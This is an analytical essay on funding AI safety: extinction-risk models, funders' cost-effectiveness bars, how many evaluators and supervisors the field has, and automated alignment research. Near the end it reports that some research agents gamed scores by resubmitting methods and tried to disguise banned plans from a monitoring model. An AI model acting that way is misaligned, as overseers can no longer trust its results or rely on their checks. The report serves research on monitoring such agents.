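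How soon they reach that point depends on θ, the measure of risk aversion from the previous section. When θ is 1, they continue for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold, and accept a total extinction risk of 33 percent. When θ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, so they stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. When θ is 3, they stop after 2.4 years.

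If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, each year brings a loss equal to 12 percent of consumption and a gain of only 10 percent, so people should stop at once for all three values of θ. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", and researchers can't use this model to choose a stopping date if they don't know whether the risk is 1 percent or 2.

In his second model, people face the risk once, rather than every year, when they decide whether to adopt AI. AI either kills everyone immediately or raises growth from 2 percent a year to 10. The table shows the highest risk of extinction they should accept, including in cases where AI makes consumption infinite or cuts the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5.

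| Risk aversion θ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When θ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk because utility has an upper limit, which is also why Growiec and Prettner's planner was so cautious. Longer lives don't run into that limit. Jones adds a 1 percent annual discount rate to a 1 percent death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2 percent to 1.5. That makes the future a third more valuable and justifies a 25 percent risk before counting any growth. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on medical advances, unless θ is close to 1.

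Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and θ at 2, discounting the future much less reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't affect death rates. If AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because all later generations also live longer.

This is compatible with *Astronomical Waste* because the two works are about different choices. People in Jones's second model have to adopt AI now or lose its benefits forever. If they could adopt it a year later at lower risk, all but the first of those generations would still get the longer lives, and waiting would do very little harm to the long-run future. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling and only then apply his limits.

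In *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), Houlden extended Jones's work to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 he reported that his code had missed the best solutions, and that after the correction, pausing is best in some cases.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Anyone who thinks the first is worse should accept less risk than his table allows.

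### When standing still is dangerous

Jones's models assume that a world without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reject this assumption for technology in general. Nuclear weapons already exist and would remain dangerous even if progress stopped.

Their argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of risk. State risk builds up while the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having engineered pathogens and no good defence against them. Step risk comes from making a particular advance, such as switching on the first superintelligence, however long it takes to get there. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) attributes the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and says that the philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk".

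Faster progress reduces state risk because the world spends less time in each dangerous condition. Call the probability per month of a catastrophe, if none has happened yet, the hazard. Then:

chance of survival = e^(−total), where total = hazard × months, added up over every stage

Suppose a world without defences against pathogens faces a catastrophe hazard of 0.01 percent per month and needs 50 years to develop those defences. The cumulative hazard is 0.0001 × 600 = 0.06, which means a 5.8 percent chance of catastrophe. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance falls to 3 percent. The hazard may be higher in some years than it would have been with slower progress, but the world faces it for fewer years.

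Step risk doesn't fall in this way. Suppose the same progress requires ten dangerous experiments, each with a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Doing them sooner leaves their combined risk at 4.9 percent, unless hurrying makes each one more dangerous.

| Pace of progress | State risk | Step risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.8% | 4.9% | 10.4% |
| Twice as fast, experiments equally safe | 3.0% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
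| Twice as fast, each experiment twice as risky | 3.0% | 9.6% | 12.2% |

In this example, doubling the pace lowers total risk as long as the danger of each experiment stays below about 0.8 percent. More generally, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises step risk if doubling the number of experiments per year more than doubles the yearly danger. In that case there may be a safest speed, but it is above zero whenever there is any state risk.

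Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that growth makes people more willing to pay for safety. As people get richer, they value another dollar of consumption less and survival more, as in Jones's first model. The hazard can therefore rise at first and later fall as society spends more on protection, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar rise and fall for inequality.

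The argument works only if some risky technology already exists, further progress eventually makes the world safer from it, and governments respond to the danger. If the world were perfectly safe when technology stayed as it is, there would be no state risk for faster development to reduce. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024), an earlier version, allows that sufficiently extreme policy failures, or a large enough direct effect of speed on risk, would reverse the result.

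AI could cause that kind of failure. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI system's values might become fixed before people realise that further growth is increasing the danger. People would then be richer and more willing to pay for safety, but they could no longer change the system.

The 2024 version also concerns acceleration across all technologies (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024). Speeding up AI alone brings AI's step risk forward, and it reduces state risk only if AI shortens some other dangerous period, for instance by designing vaccines quickly. Slowing AI alone can be worthwhile if safety researchers use the time to make the step less dangerous while work on vaccines continues at full speed.

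State risk also changes how long a delay is worthwhile for people who count future generations. In the earlier example, the launch's risk falls from 10 to 9 percent. If other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year until a successful launch removes them, that reduction is worth a delay of about 11 years, rather than 11 million, because by the twelfth year the other dangers would have cancelled out the gain.

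A one-year delay raises the chance of a successful launch from 90 to 91 percent, a relative increase of 1.1 percent. Waiting that year therefore reduces the total risk only if the other dangers are below about 1.1 percent a year. Some of that yearly danger may come from AI systems already in use, which people could still misuse to make weapons while newer systems were paused.

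## Comparing a safety grant with what it displaces

A charitable funder has a limited sum to give away, and it can't raise taxes to pay for safety or order laboratories to slow down. A grant to a safety group leaves less for malaria nets, vaccines or other causes. To choose between them, the funder has to compare how much good each would do per dollar.

### How a funder sets its bar

*Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) describes the ideal procedure, in which a funder lists every grant it could make, ranks them by expected good per dollar and funds them from the top down until the money runs out. The last grant on the list to receive money sets the bar for funding, and the funder rejects anything that would do less good per dollar.

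They illustrate this with two charities. The first $10 million for malaria nets might do 1,100 times as much good as the funder's benchmark (1,100x) and the next $10 million 1,000 times as much, because the charity can buy more nets and hand them out in a place with slightly less malaria. The first $10 million for research on new malaria treatments might score 2,000x, but the next $10 million only 500x, because there may not be enough specialists to hire. A funder that ranks all four grants together gets these bars:

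| Budget | What the last $10 million pays for | Funding bar |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Research | 2,000x |
| $20 million | Nets | 1,100x |
| $30 million | More nets | 1,000x |
| $40 million | More research | 500x |

A funder with $40 million sets a much lower bar for grants than one with $10 million, but a safety grant that scored 300x would still fall below that bar.

The ranking also includes grants in future years, because a funder can invest money now and give it away later. A safety grant made today may displace a vaccine programme in 2035. Berger and Favaloro imagine a list of every possible grant over 50 years, and they estimate from a rough model that a funder should spend 8 to 10 percent of its remaining assets each year.

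### What changed in 2026

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell both lowered their bars in 2026, but they measure good in different units.

Coefficient Giving scores grants as multiples of the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that a 1 percent raise is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone who earns $500. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* values a year of healthy life at $100,000 on this scale, so a health grant scores 2,000x if it saves a healthy year for $50 and 1,000x if it does so for $100. In July 2026, Coefficient cut its bar for global health and wellbeing grants from about 2,000x to about 1,000x (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

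GiveWell (2026) measures good against doubling the consumption of someone who lives on $2.15 a day. It estimates that a dollar spent at its benchmark buys about 0.003 of a doubling, so one doubling costs roughly $330. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) confirms that its funding bar fell from 8 to 6 times this benchmark. A programme now qualifies if it does as much good as one doubling for about $55, whereas the limit used to be about $42.

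Coefficient estimates that 1,000x on its own scale is roughly 4.5x on GiveWell's, which made its new bar lower than GiveWell's. When two bars differ, a funder can do more good by moving money to the area with the higher bar. This gap was the main reason Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion.

A lower bar also means that a safety grant displaces less good. At the old bar, a $10 million safety grant displaced about 200,000 years of healthy life that the money could have saved elsewhere. At the new bar, it displaces about 100,000, so extra money has halved the loss but is far from eliminating it.

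The cut may not last. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, explained the earlier levels in 2021, and Berger and Oehlsen explained the 2023 increase:

| Date | Coefficient's bar | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 100x | The alternative was cash for very poor people |
| 2019 | About 1,000x | GiveWell had unfunded programmes at that level |
| July 2022 | 1,100–1,200x | Assets had fallen about 40% in the year |
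| 2023 | Just over 2,000x | Lower assets, more grants against catastrophic risks, better health opportunities |
| December 2025 | About 2,000x | Assets had recovered, but so had the supply of good grants |
| July 2026 | About 1,000x | Much more giving expected in future |

In 2023, Coefficient's work on catastrophic risks, which includes AI, displaced some of its spending on global health. Its assets had shrunk while its opportunities to reduce those risks had grown, so it planned to spend less on health than it had expected and set a higher standard for health grants.

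The 2026 cut relies on money that other donors haven't yet given. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says future funding is as likely to be far larger than expected as it is to be "low or zero". If it is zero, Coefficient will have funded 1,000x grants with money it could have saved for better ones. It is spending now anyway, because charities need time to grow and new donors will fund the cheapest opportunities first.

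### When a higher cost per life is good news

Lowering the bar means paying more to save each additional life. In August 2026 The Economist reported that the marginal cost of saving a child could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more. Alexander Berger argued there that this would be good news. Charities fund the cheapest ways of saving lives first, so the marginal cost rises once donors have paid for those.

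A standard curve for diminishing returns gives a sense of how many more children that could mean:

good done by the next dollar = constant × spending^(−η)

The exponent η (eta) measures how fast returns fall as spending grows. In 2021 Open Philanthropy used 0.375 for GiveWell's programmes, which means that doubling spending cuts the good done by the next dollar by 23 percent. Spending would have to grow about 19-fold for that good to fall to a third. Donors would then save about six times as many children, even though saving the last few would cost $15,000 each. Nobody fitted the curve to growth on that scale, so the sixfold figure is a rough guide.

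GiveWell expects to grant around $1 billion in 2026, 2.4 times its 2025 total, but it attributes only about $90 million of the increase to lowering its bar from 8x to 6x. The overall increase is close to the 2.2-fold rise that this curve implies for such a cut, but much of the new money is going to programmes that would have passed the old bar. GiveWell's research team has grown from 38 people to 79 in two years, and a funder that looks harder for good grants can spend more without lowering its standards as far.

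Berger's argument applies only when the price rises because donors have already funded the cheaper opportunities. If nets became more expensive because the price of insecticide rose, saving the next life could also cost $15,000, but no additional lives would have been saved.

### Splitting a budget that grows tenfold

A funder can use the same curve to divide money between safety and global health. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives the curve from the simple assumption that there are a few excellent ways to spend money and many more mediocre ones. Halving the bar for funding makes about six times as much spending worthwhile if η is 0.375, but only twice as much if η is 1.

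Open Philanthropy expected returns to research and advocacy to fall about as fast as a curve with η at 1, because this work depends on people more than on supplies. Suppose AI safety is similar. A funder with $100 million gives $50 million to safety and $50 million to health, and the next dollar would do equal good in either. Its budget then grows to $1 billion. If *S* is the new safety budget and *H* the new health budget, both in millions, the best split is the one that keeps the last dollars equal:

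(S/50)^(−1) = (H/50)^(−0.375), where S + H = 1,000

The answer is $145 million for safety and $855 million for health. Safety gets nearly three times as much as before, but only about 11 percent of the new money. The split changes a great deal with the funder's assumptions:

| Assumption | Safety | Health or other cause | New bar, as % of old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to safety fall faster (η of 1 against 0.375) | $145 million | $855 million | 34% |
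| Returns fall equally slowly (both 0.375) | $500 million | $500 million | 42% |
| Returns to the other cause fall faster (0.375 against 1) | $855 million | $145 million | 34% |
| First case, but safety grants prove 10 times as good | $816 million | $184 million | 61% |
| First case, but other donors add $100 million to safety | $51 million | $949 million | 33% |

Most of the new money should go to safety if safety work can grow easily and the alternative can't. For example, safety researchers might find good uses for large amounts of cheap compute, while the alternative is drug research with few qualified scientists. Safety should also get most of the new money if the funder had badly underestimated it, perhaps because a new technique made every project more useful. In the first case, safety grants would have to be more than about four times as good as the funder had thought for safety to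 deserve over half of the new money.

The last row is probably the most relevant to funders now. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger predicts "historically large increases" in giving to AI safety. In this example, if other donors put $100 million into the field, the funder should leave its own safety budget almost unchanged and send nearly all its new money to health. A funder that ignores other donors' plans could easily pay for safety projects far below its bar.

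Nobody has measured η for AI safety, and the example also assumes a funder that holds every cause to the same bar. Coefficient uses a common bar within global health and wellbeing, but not when it compares that work with reducing catastrophic risks. For that comparison it practises what it calls worldview diversification, giving each broad moral outlook a budget instead of letting one calculation decide everything.

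### Does safety have first claim?

The argument from scale is easiest to judge in healthy years of life, the unit health funders already use. About 8 billion people are alive, with an average of roughly 40 years left each, so they would lose about 320 billion years of life if humanity went extinct. If health grants save a healthy year for every $100, $1 billion saves 10 million years. A $1 billion safety programme does as much good if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points.

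| Money spent on safety | Cut in risk needed at 1,000x | Cut needed at 2,000x |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million (about Coefficient's technical safety grants in 2025) | 0.0004 points | 0.0009 points |
| $1 billion | 0.003 points | 0.006 points |

The billion dollars has to remove about 1/320 of the risk if we estimate that risk at 1 percent, but nearly a third of it if we estimate it at 0.01 percent. No one could reasonably expect a reduction of nearly a third.

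This test is about 100 times harder to pass than the earlier one for the American government, which valued each American life at $10 million. The health funder counts the whole world's population, which increases the estimated benefit of safety spending, but it could otherwise save lives for far less than $10 million each. A programme could therefore be an excellent use of taxes but a poor use of Coefficient's money.

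Counting future generations, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*, makes it far easier for a safety grant to beat what it displaces. But global health grants change the future too, because a child who survives malaria may have children and grandchildren. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden conclude that, in standard population models, it is not. So a funder who counts descendants for safety grants has to count them for health grants too. How much this narrows the gap depends on whether saving a life permanently raises the population or families and later economic conditions cancel the effect.

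Supporters of AI safety funding also argue that the field is neglected. Berger told Smith that Coefficient took up AI safety when it looked like "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Global health has much larger backers, such as the Gates Foundation. In a neglected field, the first dollars can go to the best projects because other donors haven't funded them.

Neglect is a reason to look at a field, but the projects still have to be good, because donors also ignore fields where nothing works. In the conversation with Berger, the political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that AI safety may not stay neglected for long. He thought the field might already have a great deal of money, with much more on the way, which would make neglect a weaker reason to fund it.

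### What health grants have that safety grants lack

Health funders can often check whether their grants work. In one large randomised trial, mass distribution of an antibiotic cut child deaths by roughly 14 percent. No one can run a similar trial to test whether an AI safety grant reduces the risk of human extinction.

Even experienced evaluators disagree widely when evidence is thin. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes an exercise in which each organisation scored a sample of the other's grants. Coefficient scored GiveWell's grants, mostly for well-tested health programmes, only 11 percent higher than GiveWell did. It scored its own grants, which include more speculative research and policy work, about three times as high as GiveWell did. The exercise didn't include AI safety grants, for which the gap could well be larger.

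A threefold disagreement can decide whether a grant goes ahead. If Coefficient scores a research project at 2,500x, GiveWell's approach might put it near 830x, and the project passes Coefficient's 2026 bar only on the first estimate. A funder that picks the highest scores from a long list will also tend to pick the grants whose value it has overestimated most, which is a reason to lean towards the lower figure.

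Coefficient argues that a risky grant can still be a good bet. It treats a 10 percent chance of a 30,000x result as equal to a near-certain 3,000x, and expects a few great successes to make up for many failures. This reasoning is sound if the 10 percent estimate is roughly right. Funders eventually learn how often such bets succeed in health research, but in AI safety they have only indirect evidence, such as test results.

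Berger says the early safety bets have "aged really well". OpenAI's decision to call in Redwood after the Hugging Face attack is some evidence for that, because it suggests Coefficient correctly predicted which skills people would need. The decision is much weaker evidence that the grants lowered the risk of extinction.

The most troubling objection to safety grants is that people die whom the same money could have saved. At $5,000 per life, the $140 million that Coefficient spent on technical safety in 2025 could have saved about 28,000 people, most of them young children. A defender can reply that an AI catastrophe would also kill children in the same places, and that a chance of preventing it counts as saving lives. That reply works only if the grants reduce the risk enough to pass the test above, so a funder shouldn't accept it for a project with no plausible way of doing so.

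Some people make the opposite complaint, that health spending is displacing more important work. Dalva called Coefficient's increase for GiveWell a bad decision, but became much less opposed after learning that its other areas were growing too. Growth in every area makes the choice easier to accept, but the extra $825 million could still have gone to safety. Whether it should have depends on whether safety had enough projects that met the funding bar to use the money.

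Expecting powerful AI soon can be a reason to spend faster on health as well as on safety, so it doesn't show that safety is the better choice. Coefficient thinks that safe, transformative AI could make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less aid. If so, money for malaria nets does more good now than it will later.

### The dangers of easy money

In April 2022, when the effective altruism movement seemed to have more money than it could use, George Rosenfeld published *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* on the movement's forum. He worried that lavish spending would put outsiders off and make it harder for members to think clearly. A month later William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders and an adviser to the FTX Future Fund, accepted that extravagance was a risk but also warned against being too cautious to fund ambitious projects.

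Plentiful money can weaken standards without anyone deciding to lower them. Berger and Oehlsen said in 2023 that Coefficient's bar controlled its individual grants less tightly than GiveWell's did. Programme staff had their own annual budgets, and about 75 percent of projected in-house health and wellbeing spending for 2024 depended on earlier commitments. Berger and Oehlsen expected the leadership to judge some grants to be below the bar. This system is reasonable because specialists often know their fields better than their managers do, but a published bar of 1,000x doesn't guarantee that every grant meets it.

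When the bar falls from 2,000x to 1,000x, a worthless $1 million grant displaces half as much good. But if the budget also grows tenfold and the same share of it goes to worthless projects, the total loss is five times as large. Funders therefore have more reason to check their grants when money is plentiful.

Money can also change why people work on safety. If a safety job pays well and includes free travel, some people will take it without caring much about the risks of AI, and some who have doubts will keep quiet to protect their income. A commenter on Berger and Oehlsen's post feared that a large influx of money could give the animal welfare movement an "activist form of dutch disease". Dutch disease is the damage that an oil or gas boom can do to a country's other industries. The same could happen in AI safety if grants drew people away from useful work that was harder to fund.

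If pay were kept low, people with children or debts couldn't afford to take the jobs. Low pay would also favour people who already share the movement's beliefs, making independent thinking less likely. A funder can reduce the pressure to agree by paying for skilled work whatever its conclusions, including work that shows a favoured safety technique is useless.

Harm to a movement's reputation is harder to estimate, because much of it falls on groups that never received the money. Berger says effective altruism has taken "a lot of reputational hits". The FTX fraud probably did much more damage than any expensive retreat, so we can't tell from the events of 2022 how much harm the spending alone would have done. A funder can still consider how a particular expense would look to a legislator or a potential recruit. A costly experiment on a dangerous model is usually much easier to defend than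 a luxury hotel for the people discussing it, and the hotel probably adds little to the research.

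## Turning a large budget into useful work

If a funder gives a research group of ten people enough money for a hundred, the group can't do ten times as much research next month. It first has to find and train ninety people, and the original ten have to stop their research to do the hiring. A field's absorptive capacity is how much extra money it can turn into useful work in a given time.

Several things can limit how much useful work a large budget produces. Someone at the funder has to read and judge each proposal. New researchers need experienced ones to supervise them, and a bigger organisation needs managers and staff to handle payroll and contracts. Even a fully staffed group needs problems defined clearly enough for people to tell whether they are making progress.

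### The people who judge grants

Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) repeats the figure in its review of the evidence on hiring. Hazell made the estimate in about 20 minutes in March 2026 and has little confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers would raise it to between 70 and 90.

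These people directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. How much they can handle depends on how carefully they look at each grant:

yearly grants = evaluators × (hours each ÷ hours per grant) × average grant

Suppose 45 evaluators each spend 1,200 hours a year on grants. Each grant they make takes 30 hours, including time spent on proposals they reject, and the average grant is $250,000. Together they give away $450 million. To give away the $1.85 billion a year that safety work got in the earlier example of AI donors' pledges, they could change any one of these:

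| | At $450 million a year | At $1.85 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 45 | 185 |
| Average grant | $250,000 | $1.03 million |
| Hours per grant | 30 | 7 |

Hiring 140 more evaluators, for a total of 185, could take from about a year and a half to six years. The shorter estimate assumes the whole group grows as fast as the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, which went from 4 to 10 in a year. But by Hazell's rough count, Coefficient's staff for catastrophic risks grew only 2 to 2.5 times in the three years to the end of 2025, and at that pace the hiring would take between four and a half and six years. Funders are slow to hire partly because a new grantmaker's mistakes are harder to catch than those of a researcher, whose paper a manager can check before it goes out.

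The political theorist Rob Reich told Asterisk that rich donors in Silicon Valley want their giving to be effective, to be finished in their lifetimes and to need very few staff. He thinks they can usually have only two of the three. He suggests giving the money to an organisation like Coefficient, which has about 180 staff, or hiring on the scale of the Gates Foundation, which has one or two thousand. In AI safety, giving the money to Coefficient mostly leaves the same few dozen evaluators to decide how to spend it. Coefficient probably already provides well over half of the field's philanthropic money, and its grantmakers say they lack the time to consider everything they would like to fund.

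### Who else is missing

The field has plenty of young researchers. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, at least twice the estimated 1,000 people who now work in the field full time. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

Supervisors are much harder to find. At MATS, a large training programme for researchers, 80 percent of alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. At that rate, 2,000 graduates would add 1,600 people to the field. If each supervisor could take four of them, they would need 400 supervisors, or two-fifths of everyone now in the field. Employers cope by hiring only people who can already work on their own, which leaves many graduates without a job. Research managers are especially scarce, although they don't need to be outstanding researchers.

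Organisations also struggle to hire heads of operations. Most candidates are either junior people who care about AI risk or experienced managers who don't, and one unfilled post can hold up several research hires. Another gap is in information security skills, which nearly half of the AI laboratory jobs on one careers charity's job board require but few programmes teach.

The evidence for other shortages is thin. Zurek found no systematic data on whether the field lacks leaders and no solid evidence that it has too few founders. A shortage of leaders would be easy to miss, because a researcher may fill a departing director's post out of duty. Almost no public information exists on what policy organisations need, and the most comprehensive post on the subject dates from 2023. No one has published a reliable count of the field's workforce for 2026, so the figure of 1,000 could be far too high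 or too low.

Much of what Zurek found comes from Coefficient and MATS. Coefficient employs grantmakers and MATS trains researchers, so both would notice a shortage of supervisors or evaluators sooner than a shortage of, say, lobbyists.

### Ways to spend faster

**Larger grants to existing groups** save the most evaluation time, because the funder already knows the people. But a group that doubles every year has about half its staff in their first year. A group of 20 would grow to 160 in three years, and most of its original researchers would probably be managing people. If the group can't hire fast enough, unspent money accumulates and posts stay open for months.

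New institutions could absorb more money. Reich thinks universities could take $100 million or $1 billion fairly quickly, as they did from nineteenth-century industrialists. Clara Collier, Asterisk's editor, replied that student numbers are falling. For safety research, whom the university would hire matters more. An existing university might also spend the gift on work it would have done anyway. Independent groups need founders, and Zurek points out that people usually earn the credibility to start one through research, which doesn't teach them to run an organisation. New groups may also recruit most of their staff from existing ones, which would barely change the number of people working on safety.

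**Prizes** pay for results, so the funder doesn't have to predict who will succeed. They suit problems where anyone can check the answer, such as building a test that catches a known kind of sabotage. Nobody knows how to write prize rules for proving that a superhuman model is honest. Prizes also favour people who can afford to work unpaid until the judging. A badly designed prize attracts entries that satisfy the rules but that nobody uses.

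**Regranting** means letting trusted individuals give away part of a funder's money. If 50 people each spend 200 hours a year on it, they add 10,000 hours of evaluation, about as much as eight full-time evaluators. They can also fund people a large funder has never heard of. But the best regrantors are often senior researchers, so regranting takes time from research that the field is already short of. Regranting has failed if the regrantors mostly fund their friends or all fund the same applicants.

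**Lighter review** can produce more useful work even if it lets through more useless grants. Suppose that 15 percent of grants are useless after a 30-hour review and 30 percent after a 7-hour one. With the longer review, evaluators give away $450 million, of which about $380 million does some good. With the shorter one, they give away $1.85 billion, of which about $1.3 billion does some good. The extra $1.4 billion buys about 65 cents of useful work per dollar, which is worthwhile unless the money could do more good elsewhere. However, the share of useless grants will rise above 30 percent as applicants learn that nobody is looking closely. The calculation also leaves out projects that do harm.

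Raising everyone's pay is an expensive way to attract more people. If 1,000 people cost $200,000 each a year and a 50 percent raise attracts another 100, the annual bill rises from $200 million to $330 million, an increase of $1.3 million for each extra person. Raising pay by $100,000 for only the 50 hardest posts to fill would cost $5 million a year. Zurek notes that leading a safety organisation often brings no more reward than doing research, so managers' pay is a sensible place to start. If salaries rise much faster than the number of people in the field, employers are mostly bidding against each other for the same people.

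### How failure would show

The total amount granted is a poor guide to whether the money is doing any good, because it rises either way. A funder could instead ask its grantees how many hours they spent talking to funders last year. When several donors compete to back the same few groups, their leaders can spend much of the year in meetings. The funder could also check how much of its new money went to organisations it had never funded before.

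A better but slower test is for evaluators to write down, when they approve a grant, what they expect it to produce and how confident they are, then check the results two years later. If they gave their grants a 70 percent chance of working and only 40 percent worked, the funder knows that its judgment got worse as its budget grew. This takes about an hour per grant, which is easier to find when evaluators spend 30 hours on each grant than when they spend 7.

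### Trusted insiders or a wider circle

Funders who need more evaluators can hire people their staff already trust, or look outside those circles first. Zurek interviewed an anonymous AI policy grantmaker who defended hiring young people from inside the movement. The grantmaker argued that senior safety researchers are too valuable in their current jobs, and that experienced outsiders have not always succeeded in the role. In the grantmaker's view, the most important qualities, such as caring about the right goals and taking initiative, don't depend on experience. The grantmaker also doubted that years of political advocacy teach people much, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked. Zurek adds that the grantmaker had started in grantmaking early in their career.

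Critics worry that a small circle will keep funding people like themselves. If evaluators come from the same few institutions and cities, they can all miss the same good projects, and giving them more money won't fix that. One commenter on Zurek's review disputed her claim that almost nobody outside AI safety has experience building a field. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is about 130 years old and has millions of members, and labour and religious movements also have long experience of organising. Another commenter complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and the few open to applicants elsewhere are for technical people.

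Weak feedback gives less reason to favour insiders than the grantmaker thinks. If experienced advocates can't tell which of their actions worked, a funder can't easily tell whether its trusted juniors are choosing well either. Shared values may still help, since an evaluator who doesn't care about catastrophic risk could spend the money on something else.

The case for looking outside the AI safety field is strongest for operations, policy and security, because many people in other industries have experience in these areas. It is weaker for research on models that deceive their developers, because few people outside the field have worked on that. Waiting to bring in outsiders before spending anything would also delay useful work. A funder could instead let outside evaluators award a tenth of its budget now and, after two years, compare their grants with those made by its own staff.

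### Can AI researchers do the work?

A field that can't hire enough people might buy AI labour instead. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents that study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers on that problem.

A larger test followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models:

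- flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes
- obeying disguised harmful requests
- following instructions hidden in documents
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- leaking private information
- exploiting loopholes in a task
- hiding uncertainty

For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored it on three to five tests. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it clearly damaged the small model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

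The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two tests and 10 percent on a third has an ordinary average of 63 percent but a geometric mean of 43 percent. A method that closes none of the gap on one test scores zero overall.

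The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a further check.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. They averaged 2.5 years of experience and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours.

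Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the humans got one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random errors of about 3 points, the luckiest would look about 8 points better than it was. On three of the seven behaviours, the agents had little to beat, because no human idea scored above zero without failing the check on general abilities.

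Anthropic's summary makes the difference between the agents and the humans look larger than it was. For deception, it says the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. But the 20 percent is the average of six people's proposals, while the 85 percent is the average of the agents' best results across several runs. The summary also says the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, so one person's single attempt closed more than 60 percent of the gap.

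The agents cost about $4 an hour each, not counting chips, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, so the agents' time for all ten behaviours cost under $10,000. Agents this cheap make safety research more productive, but to spend $1 billion on such work, a funder would need far more problems with reliable tests, which people still have to supply.

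### What people still had to do

People chose the behaviours and selected or built the tests. Tests have to be adapted to each model and replaced as models improve. When a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have a test for it, the agents have no target to work towards. Chen and colleagues also expect people to refine the agents' best methods.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, but that doesn't show they can do without human research. All of them began by reading human-written papers. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods built on one published technique. In a single trial without the reading stage, their score fell from 29 to 21 percent.

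People also have to make sure the agents are honest. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try to get a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewing model. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide the cheating and that future ones might.

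Many important safety questions have no test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that, even if no AI agent was trying to deceive anyone, agents could produce convincing research on these questions with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. Judging this research would require the same scarce senior people who now supervise juniors and assess grants.

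AI may not save evaluators much time yet either. According to Zurek, people who run fellowships are very sceptical of using it to screen applications, except sometimes to reject the most obvious mismatches.

Harder problems would cost more. Half-hour experiments let the agents try 150 methods with 75 hours of chip time. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked for two days, 150 trials would take 7,200 hours of chip time, even if each ran on a single chip. A laboratory would then have to decide when to free up the chips, and a donor whether to pay for the work now or wait until it was cheaper.

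### Spend now or save?

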